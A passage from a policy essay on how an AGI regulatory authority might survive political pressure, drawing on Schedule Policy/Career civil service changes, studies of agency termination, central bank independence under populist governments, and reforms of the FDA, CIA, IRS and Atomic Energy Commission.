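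OPM had estimated that the change would affect about 50,000 people, or 2% of the federal workforce. The law professor Nicholas Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, found that the June order covered only about 8,000 employees, in just over 4,800 listed positions. According to OPM's director, Scott Kupor, 97% of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the standard pay scale. The president's budget office listed 137 positions in a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture listed 81 in a workforce of over 74,000.

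Many of the jobs involve budgets, purchasing or personnel, but the CDC's list includes epidemiologists and physicians. Bednar suspects that the administration started with senior managers because removing their protections is easiest to defend in court, and that it will add others if it wins. The rule would allow this. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Holds Broad Power Over Which Federal Jobs Lose Protections* (2026) reports that the rule sets no limit on the number of jobs affected, and that agency heads may rewrite a job's duties to make it a policy job.

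### What do reclassified employees lose?

| | Ordinary career job | Schedule Policy/Career |
|---|---|---|
| Before dismissal | Notice and a chance to respond | No right to either |
| Poor performance | Usually a chance to improve first | No such chance required |
| Appeal against dismissal | To the Merit Systems Protection Board | None to the board |
| Complaint of retaliation for whistleblowing | To the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency | To the employing agency |

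OPM's *Questions and Answers on Schedule Policy/Career Final Regulations* (2026) explains that agencies must still hire these employees on merit and may not demand a pledge of loyalty to the president or punish whistleblowers. Discrimination law still applies, and a union contract may give some employees another way to challenge a dismissal. But an employee who thinks her agency has illegally retaliated must now ask that same agency to investigate.

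### The government's case

OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) argues that removal restrictions "entrench bureaucratic policy-resistance". Voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and the president must delegate much of it to career staff. If those staff can obstruct the programme and keep their jobs, the election has changed less than voters intended. Chief Justice Roberts made a similar argument about commissioners in *Slaughter*.

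OPM also points out that strong job protection is fairly recent. The Pendleton Act of 1883 required competitive examinations for some federal jobs but left managers largely free to dismiss people. Its supporters thought managers would have little reason to fire a competent official if they could not give the job to a political ally. Veterans gained a right of appeal outside their agency in 1944, and most other employees only in the 1970s. A merit system can therefore exist without appeals, but this history is less reassuring for an agency whose findings annoy the president, because an administration might be satisfied with firing an official and leaving the job empty.

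The third argument is about poor performance. In the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), Trump cites surveys in which only a quarter of federal supervisors thought they could remove a seriously underperforming employee, and barely two-fifths thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct. OPM adds that the Department of Health and Human Services, with 90,000 employees, removed only five, four and seven tenured career staff for poor performance in three successive years. Those figures leave out people who resigned under pressure or lost their jobs for misconduct, but they are still strikingly low. They are a good reason to make dismissal faster throughout the government, but not to remove protection specifically from staff who influence policy.

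The *Amended Complaint* (2026) from Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group suing to stop the change, quotes some officials describing a different aim. Before he became vice-president, J.D. Vance said he would advise Trump to fire every mid-level bureaucrat and "replace them with our people". When Trump signed the June order, the White House said he was keeping his promise to "dismantle the deep state". The group naturally picked the most damaging remarks, but they were public statements by people with power over the policy.

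OPM's hiring practices have also made its assurances about merit less credible. OPM asked applicants for many federal jobs to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would advance it. According to AFGE, a federal employees' union that challenged the question, a judge blocked it nationwide on 11 September 2026 because it probably violated free speech. OPM then replaced the question.

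### How often do officials resist, and does protection improve their work?

Paul Dans, OPM's chief of staff in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg Government that federal workers tried to "thwart and subvert" Trump by working with his opponents in Congress, leaking to the press and manoeuvring inside their agencies. Howell lists similar tactics, so the complaint has some basis. But Bernstein and Rodriguez's interviews suggest that open conflict is unusual, and neither source reports how often it happens. Agencies also differ, and six told OPM during Trump's first term that they had no jobs to reclassify. One was the National Labor Relations Board, whose former chair Marvin Kaplan, a Trump appointee, says that its board, not its career staff, makes all of its policy.

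Officials can also hold back a president's programme without intending to. The economists Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, and compared the same procurement officers under presidents of their own party and of the other party. When the president came from the other party, cost overruns on their contracts were about 8% higher and there were more delays. The economists attribute this to lower morale. OPM can fairly cite the result as evidence that officials' politics affect their work. But the threat of dismissal might not raise morale, and replacing staff to match each new president would lose their experience.

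Career officials' experience seems to help them manage programmes well. In 2007 David Lewis compared the grades that George W. Bush's budget office had given to federal programmes. Programmes run by political appointees got lower management grades than those run by career officials, although the appointees had more education and more varied careers. Managers who had served longer or had previously worked in the same bureau tended to get better grades. Bush's White House had little reason to mark down its own appointees, so political bias probably doesn't explain the gap, but the appointees may have been running programmes that were harder to manage.

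Employees in Schedule Policy/Career are still career staff, so Lewis's result does not apply to them directly. It becomes relevant if dismissals, or the fear of them, shorten their careers. That would be a serious loss for an AI agency, because skilled evaluators can earn far more in industry and job security is one of the few advantages the government can offer them.

Of the 40,500 public comments on OPM's proposal, 94% opposed it and 5% supported it. These figures are poor evidence of national opinion because people chose whether to comment, many commenters were civil servants, and one submission counted as 3,200 comments. Opinion among the wider public may well depend on who is president. Republicans' trust in the federal government rose sharply once Trump was running it, and their support for the Federal Reserve's independence fell after he won. If views of the civil service follow the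 same pattern, a president's own supporters will be the least inclined to object to a purge, though they are the voters best placed to restrain the president.

An official told reporters that the new category would help Republican and Democratic administrations equally, according to E&E News' *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*. A Democratic president could use it to remove people hired under Trump. This might make Republicans more cautious, but it could also turn senior technical jobs into political rewards that change hands at each election.

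### Where the lawsuits stand

Unions and advocacy groups have filed several lawsuits against Schedule Policy/Career. Courts put most of them on hold until Trump moved jobs into the schedule, which he did in June. The Government Accountability Project and an association of federal employees and retirees filed their revised complaint on 24 June.

The main dispute is about the phrase Congress used for exempt jobs. The challengers say the phrase is a technical term for political appointees, and point out that Dwight Eisenhower created a category for such appointees in 1953 to distinguish them from career staff. OPM says the phrase has its ordinary meaning and can cover career staff who influence policy. The challengers also argue that employees who already had job protection were entitled to notice and a hearing before losing it.

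The challengers can draw some support from an earlier case, in which a federal appeals court rejected OPM's attempt to reclassify jobs because the agency had not justified the change. But this time the president has made the transfers himself, and the law under which courts review agencies' reasoning does not cover presidents. Bednar hopes lower courts will block the policy but expects the challengers to face more hostility at the Supreme Court.

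In separate cases, the administration claims that the president can dismiss even employees who still have full protection, because Article II of the Constitution gives him the executive power. In June a full federal appeals court agreed to hear one of these cases (Erich Wagner, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, 2026). In October Judge Jesse Furman held that such firings violate the separation of powers and civil service law. Accepting the administration's argument, he wrote, would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, 2026). Another judge has since allowed a dismissed immigration judge to pursue a similar challenge (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026).

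### An evaluator and a favoured company

Suppose an evaluator at the government's AI testing centre finds that a new model can reliably help someone make a dangerous virus. The developer is close to the president. The centre's director, under pressure from the Commerce Department, wants her to report that the risk is manageable, and she refuses.

If she has ordinary job protection, the director can still shelve her report or give the next evaluation to somebody else. But if he tries to fire her, he must give her notice and let her respond. She can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, where he would have to defend his account of her work to people outside the department. She can also ask the Office of Special Counsel to investigate whether he was punishing her for reporting a danger to public safety. Neither route is certain to save her job, and the board could not decide cases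 for part of 2025, after Trump dismissed one member and another retired. Still, firing her would be slow and might draw attention to the report he wanted to suppress.

If her job is in Schedule Policy/Career, the director can dismiss her without warning. OPM has supplied a sample termination notice (Kupor, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, 2026). Under OPM's *Policy Template* for complaints, which agencies may adapt, she would have 15 business days to complain to the Commerce Department's general counsel, who works for the same secretary as the director. The general counsel must choose an unbiased official to judge the complaint and issue a decision within 60 days. The department can reconsider that decision, but the template allows no outside review.

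She could still take her findings to Congress or to the department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct. The department is not allowed to punish her for that, although its own lawyers would decide whether it had. She would have less freedom to warn the public, because the ban on retaliation does not protect public disclosures of classified information or anything else the law forbids her to reveal.

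An evaluator who knows how easily she could lose her job may change "dangerous" to "needs further study" before anyone asks, so the director might never need to dismiss her. That would leave no complaint to investigate and perhaps no record of her original judgment. A former FDA official made a similar point to Bloomberg Government, warning of the risk to civil servants whose expertise leads them to conclude that a policy is dangerous.

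The government could reply that evaluators make mistakes too. This one may be careless or biased against the company, and a false alarm could keep a useful product off the market. A director needs some way to deal with that, but asking a second team to repeat the test would, unlike firing the evaluator, show whether she was right.

For now, she would probably keep her protection. The June order's entry for NIST, the centre's parent agency, lists only policy advisers. But OPM tells agencies to review their jobs at least once a year and propose additions. The Pentagon has already taken a broad view of which jobs qualify. A notice from its civilian personnel office, DCPAS's *Second Call for Identification of Positions for Placement into Schedule Policy/Career* (2025), asked for jobs involving "analysis that is used by higher level officials to make decisions". That description fits an AI evaluator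 well. It would fit one even better at an AGI authority, where her findings could decide whether a company got a licence.

Congress could make reclassification harder by giving an AGI authority's staff their own employment system. OPM says Schedule Policy/Career does not necessarily apply to employees hired under such systems. But if the Supreme Court accepted the administration's Article II argument, a president might be able to dismiss the staff anyway.

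## Do insulated agencies survive only while few voters care about their work?

Obscurity, as well as legal protection, can keep an agency alive. Most people have never heard of most agencies, and a politician wins few votes by attacking an agency voters don't know. If obscurity has done much to protect the insulated agencies that have lasted, their survival gives little reason to expect that an AGI authority would last too, because its decisions would be in the news.

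### Quiet and noisy politics

The distinction comes from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, who studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan wrote their rules on who may take control of a company in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Organised managers generally got the rules they wanted. They had better lobbyists than their opponents, and legislators deferred to them, which mattered more than campaign donations. Few voters follow takeover law, so politicians had little reason to overrule the managers.

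Culpepper calls this quiet politics. Politics becomes noisy when many voters take a lasting interest in an issue, as they did with executive pay. Politicians then start to worry about their constituents, and companies lose much of their advantage. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes his claim that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much voters notice and care about an issue relative to others.

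His subject was companies, but the reasoning extends to expert agencies. Attacking an agency takes time and goodwill that a politician could use elsewhere, and it helps the politician only if voters care. But quiet politics also suits the industry an agency regulates. An AGI authority that nobody had heard of might be fairly safe from the ruling party while AI companies' lobbyists shaped its testing rules. This problem has persisted despite populism. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, concluded that low-salience lobbying was still thriving after a decade of noisier politics.

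### How often do agencies die?

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of how often American government agencies close used a method that could miss some closures. He compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) points out that an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 would not appear in either list. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, and so missed the independent commissions. He found that only 27 of the 421 agencies he examined had closed, which seemed to confirm political scientists' long-held belief that agencies almost never do.

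Lewis used the government's official manual to list the agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out purely advisory bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997. He counted an agency as ended if it lost its name and its functions changed, even if most of its work moved elsewhere. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining duties. The 59% therefore includes many reorganisations.

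He then estimated how an agency's risk of ending in a given year changed with who was in power. The risk was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress. It rose most, more than tripling, when one party had held both at the agency's creation and the other party now held both.

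These results fit the explanation based on party conflict better than the one based on public anger. An agency's opponents lose the fight over its creation, wait, and try again when they win power. This can happen even if voters have not changed their opinion of the agency or never had one.

### Did insulation help?

Lewis's (2004) follow-up study, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that agencies with protection from the president lasted longer. In his model, agencies whose leaders had fixed terms had about a 35% chance of surviving for 50 years, compared with 25% for the rest. Agencies with party-balance rules were more than twice as likely to last that long as those without. The difference was larger still between agencies that could bypass the president's budget office (close to 60%) and those that could not (20%).

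The result for fixed terms is statistically weak, and several of these devices tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Agencies run by boards or commissions did not last as long as those with a single head, unless the members also had fixed terms and party balance.

Lewis thinks insulated agencies last because Congress likes what they do. In his account, presidents who can direct an agency pull its policy towards their own views, while an insulated agency stays closer to the views of the average legislator, which change slowly. His one piece of indirect evidence is that agencies with fixed terms and party balance lasted longer, even though those features do not make an agency harder to abolish. He had no measure of the agencies' policies, so he had to assume that insulation affects policy in this way.

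This finding conflicts with the backlash argument, which predicts that insulation shortens an agency's life. But Lewis counted only terminations, so a commission that a president had captured by filling it with loyalists would count as a survivor. He also did not measure how much voters knew about any agency, so his results cannot show whether the insulated ones lasted because they were insulated or because few voters paid attention to them. And his data end in 1997, when a president usually needed Congress to close an agency created by statute. The dismantling of USAID in 2025 showed that a president can do much of this without Congress.

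### The dangerous early years

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) used much of the same data to study when agencies are most at risk of being closed. They expected the risk to start low, rise and then fall, whereas the usual view was that new agencies are the most vulnerable and become safer each year as they gain supporters. They reasoned that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events such as scandals and disasters, and wait until they have seen enough before closing it, because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo.

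Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of being closed was highest at around five years, although the risk in the second year was statistically indistinguishable from that in the fifth. An AGI authority created in 2027 would reach its fifth year in 2032, when Americans elect a president. Carpenter and Lewis allowed for changes of party control, so the pattern does not simply reflect the election calendar. They also found that agencies were safer during large budget deficits, perhaps because closing an agency costs money at first.

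One agency in these studies, the Office of Technology Assessment, did work similar to an AI testing centre's. It advised Congress on science and technology from 1972. It belonged to the legislative branch, so presidents could not cut its budget requests. Many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects such as health care, but they could do little while Democrats controlled Congress. Republicans won control in the 1994 elections and closed the office in 1995, saying this would save money. Few voters can have had strong feelings about the office, which kept it out of election campaigns but did not protect it once legislators who disliked it had a majority.

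Britain provides the most direct evidence on how attention affects agencies' survival. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, covers the period from 1989 to 2012 and examines the executive agencies that carry out much of the British government's work. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when media attention was high. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Having their own income gave agencies some protection.

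This supports the idea that obscurity protects agencies, but newspapers may cover an agency because a minister is already planning to close it. Journalists can also write a great deal about an agency that their readers don't care about, so media attention is not the same as public concern.

### Central banks under populist governments

Central banks are a better comparison for an AGI authority than most other agencies, because their decisions greatly affect the whole economy and sometimes draw a lot of public attention. They also exist in almost every country, so researchers can compare many governments.

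In *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024), the economist Carola Binder describes searching two business-information firms' regular country reports for signs that politicians had pressured any of 118 central banks from 2010 to 2019. About 39% of the banks faced pressure at least once, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. In a smaller comparison of 32 central banks, pressure was about twice as common where the leader used populist rhetoric. A nationalist leader or ruling party was the strongest predictor of pressure.

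Legal independence made almost no difference to how often politicians pressured central banks. Turkey's central bank ranked near the top tenth for legal protection, but it faced pressure in 60% of the quarters Binder studied. Insulation did not deter attacks, but it does not seem to have provoked them. If step 3 of the backlash argument applied to central banks, those with the strongest legal protection should have faced the most pressure.

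Populист governments also seem to get more of what they ask for from central banks. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* (Gavin and Manger, 2023) used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analyst reports. It found that populist governments were more likely to attack the central bank in public, and that their attacks preceded lower interest rates and higher inflation. Pressure from other governments did not have this effect. According to Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds*, the most populist governments could get rates lowered by 0.3 percentage points. Gavin and Manger explain this with a bargaining model, in which a populist government willing to accept serious harm from a public fight can often make the bank give way without changing any law.

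Financial markets can restrain such leaders. Investors who expect inflation sell the country's bonds or currency, and the government feels the cost within days. An AGI authority would have no such protection. Investors might even welcome an attack on it, since AI companies' share prices could rise on news that a halt was about to end.

Researchers disagree about whether populists weaken central banks' legal independence. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, in *Populism and central bank independence*, studied about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. When populism increased within a country, its central bank's legal independence tended to fall, by about 5 or 12 percentage points depending on the index. Populist governments were no more likely than others to remove governors early, perhaps because pressure had already worked. But Thies (2022), in *Populism and Central Bank Independence*, found that contemporary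 populism was not a direct threat to independence, although left-wing populists may reduce it. Legal independence was still growing worldwide. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central bank independence*, cite a count of reforms after 2016 in which 35 increased it and 7 reduced it.

Argentina is an example of how pressure can turn into control. In 2010, according to Binder, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner began using the central bank's reserves to pay for government spending. The bank's governor resigned, and a more compliant one replaced him. In 2012 the government rewrote the bank's charter so that the government could borrow reserves more freely. The bank survived, so a study that counted only abolitions would have missed the episode. Something similar seems to happen elsewhere. Jacome (2026) found that central bank lending to the government rose by a cumulative 150% after a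 new populist regime took power, especially a left-wing one.

### Does inflation bring on the attacks?

Central banks may be safer when prices are stable, because most people then pay them little attention. In *Challenges to independence*, Donald Kohn (2026), a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, calls this inattention rational but warns that public attitudes start to matter when inflation rises. He thinks the surge of 2021 to 2023 damaged confidence in the Fed, partly because of the Fed's own mistakes. The higher interest rates that followed also hurt borrowers, who could easily blame the Fed.

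But Binder suggests that long periods of low inflation also endanger independent central banks, because politicians see less need for them when inflation seems a distant risk. The share of banks under political pressure in her data peaked at 14% in early 2019, two years before inflation began to surge. Attacks therefore don't require high inflation, although her data stop too early to show whether they became more common once inflation rose.

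An AGI authority could be blamed if a disaster happened, and its restrictions could look unnecessary after years without one. The second problem would probably be worse for the authority than for a central bank, because nobody remembers a catastrophe caused by AGI, while most voters over 50 in rich countries can remember high inflation.

### Can a good reputation protect an agency better than obscurity?

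Daniel Carpenter, who worked with Lewis on the study of agencies' lifetimes, is better known for an argument that supports the opposite conclusion. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, a history of American agencies from 1862 to 1928, he argues that agencies gain freedom from politicians by becoming known for doing something valuable that no one else can do. This reputation has to spread among groups that otherwise have little in common. The Post Office won over farmers by delivering mail to their homes and moral reformers by policing obscene material. Politicians aligned with either group then found it politically risky to refuse what its officials wanted.

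On this view, an obscure agency such as the Office of Technology Assessment is weak because nobody will miss it. Kohn similarly writes that, for central banks, competence is "the strongest defense of independence". He also praises Paul Volcker, who raised interest rates sharply to end the inflation of the 1970s, for meeting the people his policy was hurting.

In the British evidence, meeting targets did not keep agencies open, which suggests that good work is not enough for an agency to survive. But few citizens know whether an agency has met its targets. Carpenter's argument is about successes that organised groups notice and value, which James and colleagues did not measure. Visible failure can lead to an agency's abolition, as when Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989 after many of the savings institutions it supervised collapsed.

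Since the benefits of a halt are hard to prove, an AGI authority would do better to build its reputation on problems that outsiders could see for themselves. If its testers showed that a model could break into hospital computers, and the developer fixed the fault before release, hospitals would have a reason to defend the authority when politicians attacked it.

### An illustration: surviving five elections

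A simple hypothetical calculation shows how obscurity and legal protection work together. Suppose that each election produces a government hostile to the agency with probability *p*, and that a hostile government destroys the agency (which can include capturing it) with probability *q*. The agency's chance of surviving one election is 1 − *pq*, and its chance of surviving *n* elections is (1 − *pq*)ⁿ.

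Insulation is supposed to reduce *q* by making the agency harder to destroy. The backlash argument is that it also increases *p* by giving politicians a reason to campaign against the agency. Obscurity reduces *p* because a party can win an election without opposing an agency its voters have never heard of.

| Hypothetical agency | *p* | *q* | Chance of surviving five elections |
|---|---|---|---|
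| Well known, strong protection | 0.5 | 0.1 | 77% |
| Well known, little protection | 0.5 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Strong protection that causes a backlash | 0.7 | 0.1 | 70% |
| Weak protection that causes a backlash | 0.7 | 0.3 | 31% |
| Protection that courts won't enforce and that causes a backlash | 0.6 | 0.4 | 25% |
| Obscure, little protection | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82% |

Strong protection is worth having even if it makes the agency a target. Cutting *q* from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the chance of survival from 33% to 77%, and a backlash that raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 would lower that chance by only seven points. No backlash of this kind could cancel the benefit, because *p* would have to quadruple to 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

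Insulation backfires when it angers people but does too little to protect the agency. If it reduces *q* only to 0.3, any backlash that raises *p* above two-thirds leaves the agency worse off than it would be with little protection. If courts refuse to enforce the protection, *q* doesn't fall at all and even a slight backlash does harm. After *Slaughter*, this is a realistic danger for an American AGI authority with fixed terms and removal protection. Voters would hear that its officials were beyond the president's control, even though the president could dismiss them. The Supreme Court's separate treatment of the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* would not obviously help.

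In this example, the obscure agency is the most likely to survive, even though it has hardly any protection. But it loses this advantage once people notice it. If *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the agency's chance of surviving the next five elections falls from 82% to 33%.

The formula treats each election as independent, although a party that wins once often wins again, and it ignores the agency's age. A backlash might also increase *q* by making a hostile government more determined, in which case even well-designed protection could fail. An agency can improve its odds of survival by never deciding anything controversial, but that would defeat the purpose of an AGI authority.

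### How salient is AI?

Polls measure public interest in AI in two ways. Many ask people how concerned they are about AI, which raises the subject for them, and they can easily answer "very". Someone can give that answer and still vote entirely on prices and health care. Other polls ask an open question, such as what the most important problem facing the country is, so people have to think of AI themselves. This is closer to measuring salience, because people have to name AI over every other issue on their minds. Many people can therefore say they are concerned about AI while very few name it, and a politician who looked only at the level of concern would overestimate how many votes could be won by attacking or defending an AI agency.

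The open question can also understate AI's importance to voters. A translator who has lost work to a chatbot may answer "jobs", and someone living beside a new data centre may answer "electricity bills". Pollsters would count neither answer as a mention of AI, though a candidate could win both votes by talking about it.

Votes are firmer evidence than either kind of poll, and in November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. AI can evidently decide votes when it involves a data centre being built nearby. It is less certain that voters would care as much about who licenses a training run, because they cannot see one.

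### Could an AGI authority stay obscure?

Parts of an AI authority's work could attract little public attention. Writing test procedures, inspecting security and hiring evaluators interest most people as little as takeover law does, and an authority that did nothing else might go unnoticed for years. If Culpepper is right, companies would have the most influence over it during those years.

An AI authority could avoid public attention only by leaving its main power, the power to halt development, unused. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order led Anthropic to cut off access to two models in June 2026, every customer who relied on them found out at once. A halt at a leading company could also move the stock market and alarm the company's workers. The company would have strong reasons to publicise the decision, and an opposition party could take up its complaint. The authority would have no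 control over how much attention followed.

Obscurity would not protect an AGI authority from the government in office either. The federal AI testing centre has a tiny budget and probably few voters could name it, yet its directors have changed repeatedly and its senior officials have come under closer White House control. Officials who already care about AI know about the centre even if voters do not. An AGI authority would interest them far more, so obscurity would give it at most a few quiet years in which to find people who would defend it.

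## When has public anger reformed an expert agency instead of destroying it?

Some American agencies that angered the public changed in response and kept most of their powers, while others closed. If the survivors had something in common that people could have noticed at the time, the designers of an AGI authority might be able to copy it.

### AIDS patients and the drug regulator

In October 1988 at least 1,000 people tried to shut down the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), outside Washington. AIDS was killing thousands of Americans, only one drug against the virus was on the market, and approving a new drug usually took three to seven years. The protesters, led by the activist group ACT UP, chanted "Seize control of the FDA!" and police arrested nearly 175 of them, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025).

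ACT UP's activists wanted promising drugs sooner, and they had taught themselves how the FDA worked. The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* reported that ACT UP considered the agency "at the crux of virtually every issue concerning treatments for AIDS" because it regulated every legal way for a patient to get an experimental drug. Closing the agency would not have helped them, since somebody still had to find out which drugs worked.

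Eight days after the protest, the FDA announced that companies could skip the last phase of human testing for some drugs against life-threatening diseases. This would cut approval times by a third to a half, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*. But the plan began with a request from a deregulation task force led by Vice President George Bush, who was then running for president. Critics complained that it included no new money, after the Reagan administration had cut the FDA's staff from 8,000 to 7,200.

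There was also a precedent for faster approval, which Nichols (1991) describes in *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS*. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of the AIDS drug AZT early because 19 of the 137 patients taking a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 taking AZT. The FDA approved the drug six months later without a final-phase trial. Nichols writes that the epidemic "prompted or accelerated" changes, some of which were already under consideration. The protest probably did more to speed up the reform than to cause it.

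Patients also gained a formal role. According to the FDA's timeline, *Learn more about Patient Engagement*, a patient representative first served on one of the agency's advisory committees in 1993, and these representatives gained the right to vote in 1996. In 1992 the FDA had made faster approval available for more drugs, but it could restrict a drug's use or require the company to keep studying the drug's benefits after approval.

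Some activists who had been among the FDA's fiercest critics later decided that its rules had become too loose. "There are standards for a reason," Spencer Cox of the Treatment Action Group told Time (*Let's Not Be Too Hasty*). In June 1994 activists wrote to the FDA's commissioner because they feared the agency would approve a new class of AIDS drugs on too little data (Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994)). Other activists wanted faster approvals, and one group backed a Republican bill to speed them up for all life-threatening diseases (Reason's *Uneasy Access*). The FDA kept its power to refuse a drug.

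An AGI authority could face similar anger if it delayed a system that might discover new medicines, but it would have less room to compromise. The FDA (1988) reasoned in its rule that seriously ill patients are "generally willing to accept greater risks". Most of the risk of an untested drug falls on the person who takes it, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

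### Putting the intelligence agencies under supervision

In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) appeared to have spied illegally on thousands of Americans. Secrecy had largely shielded the intelligence agencies from Congress and the public, though presidents could direct them. Public demand for an investigation grew, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Foreign and Domestic Spying*. In January 1975 the Senate set up a committee chaired by Frank Church, a Democrat, with John Tower, a Republican, as vice-chairman.

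The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) lists the main reforms that followed. President Gerald Ford banned political assassinations. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a court, initially of seven federal judges, to review requests to wiretap suspected foreign agents inside the United States. A 1980 law required the agencies to keep the two committees informed. The agencies could still spy abroad and, with a judge's permission, wiretap at home.

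As with the FDA, the main idea came before the outcry. Mike Mansfield, the Senate's Democratic leader, had proposed a permanent committee more than 20 years earlier, according to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026). He didn't have enough votes to create it until the scandal increased support.

It is less clear how far the two parties agreed. The National Constitution Center's *Looking back at the Church Committee* says the investigation lacked wide bipartisan support. But the surveillance act passed the Senate 95 to 1 and the House 246 to 128, according to the writer Barbara Maranzani. Some legislators who disliked seeing secrets exposed may have been content to let a court handle them in private.

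That solution could suit an AGI authority, which would also rely on secret evidence. Judges or legislators with security clearance could check whether the authority had good reason to halt a project, without publishing instructions for building a weapon, though the public would still have to trust their findings.

### What reform cost the tax collector

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had already annoyed Congress by spending $4 billion on computers that could not work together, as the Congressional Research Service's *IRS* recounts. In September 1997 the Senate Finance Committee began hearings on how the agency treated taxpayers when it seized their property. Seizures were rare, but some people lost their homes or businesses. In fiscal year 1997 the IRS took property from about 8,300 people, who together owed $1.1 billion, according to *IRS Seizures* (1999), a report by Congress's auditor,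 the GAO.

A Republican Congress passed an act to reform the IRS in 1998, and Bill Clinton, a Democrat, signed it. The act responded to a belief that the IRS had put revenue ahead of fairness, according to GAO's *IRS Restructuring Act* (2000). The act gave taxpayers new protections and created an oversight board, an independent taxpayer advocate and a specialised inspector general. The IRS kept its power to collect taxes and seize property.

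Property seizures by the IRS fell by 98% over about four years, and face-to-face audits fell from 775,000 in 1996 to 392,000 in 1999. Auditors reviewing the agency had found weak protections for taxpayers, but they also considered seizures necessary to get people to pay.

The reform was not the only cause. GAO's *Tax Administration* found that between 1995 and 2001 tax returns rose by 10% while IRS staff fell by 14%. Enforcement lost a disproportionate share of staff as the IRS put more effort into helping taxpayers. Some of this decline came before the hearings, but the hearings made it politically difficult to reverse.

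An AGI authority could likewise satisfy its critics by halting fewer projects, and would then count as reformed even though it was doing little of its main work.

### Dividing the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. In 1956, while the commission was still deciding whether to allow construction of a reactor near Detroit, its chairman told Congress that he had agreed to attend the groundbreaking. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the commission then granted the permit even though its safety advisers had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could operate safely. Part of the reactor's fuel later melted, without releasing any radiation.

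By the late 1960s the AEC had angered both supporters and opponents of nuclear power. Its caseload had grown sixfold but its staff by only half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Utilities wanted faster licences, while critics wanted stricter rules on radiation, reactor safety and the choice of sites. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) own history, both sides eventually agreed that separate agencies should regulate and promote nuclear power. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, gave regulation to the new NRC, and gave promotion to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts how both successors survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

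Criticism continued after the split. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in parts of the NRC. The NRC became much stricter and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Plant operators then complained that its inspectors were arbitrary. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican, threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it focused on measured performance and serious risks. Two years later the NRC introduced a new inspection system that both the industry and a prominent safety campaigner praised.

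At the time, the law protected the NRC's commissioners from dismissal over policy, but they still changed course because Congress controlled their money, so insulation from the president need not prevent reform. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* proposes an AGI authority that would fund itself. Congress could not threaten that authority's budget as Domenici threatened the NRC's.

The AEC's history is also relevant to the American AI testing centre, which both tests models and defends American technology against foreign regulation. If the centre became a licensing body and kept both jobs, any approval could look like a favour to the industry.

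### Two institutions that closed

Republicans in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995), in the New York Times, described it as "little known to the public". The complaints about it came from legislators and conservative writers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes charges that the office was slow, duplicated other agencies' work and had a liberal bias. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and Congress sometimes made its decision before they were finished. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan "pernicious and distorted".

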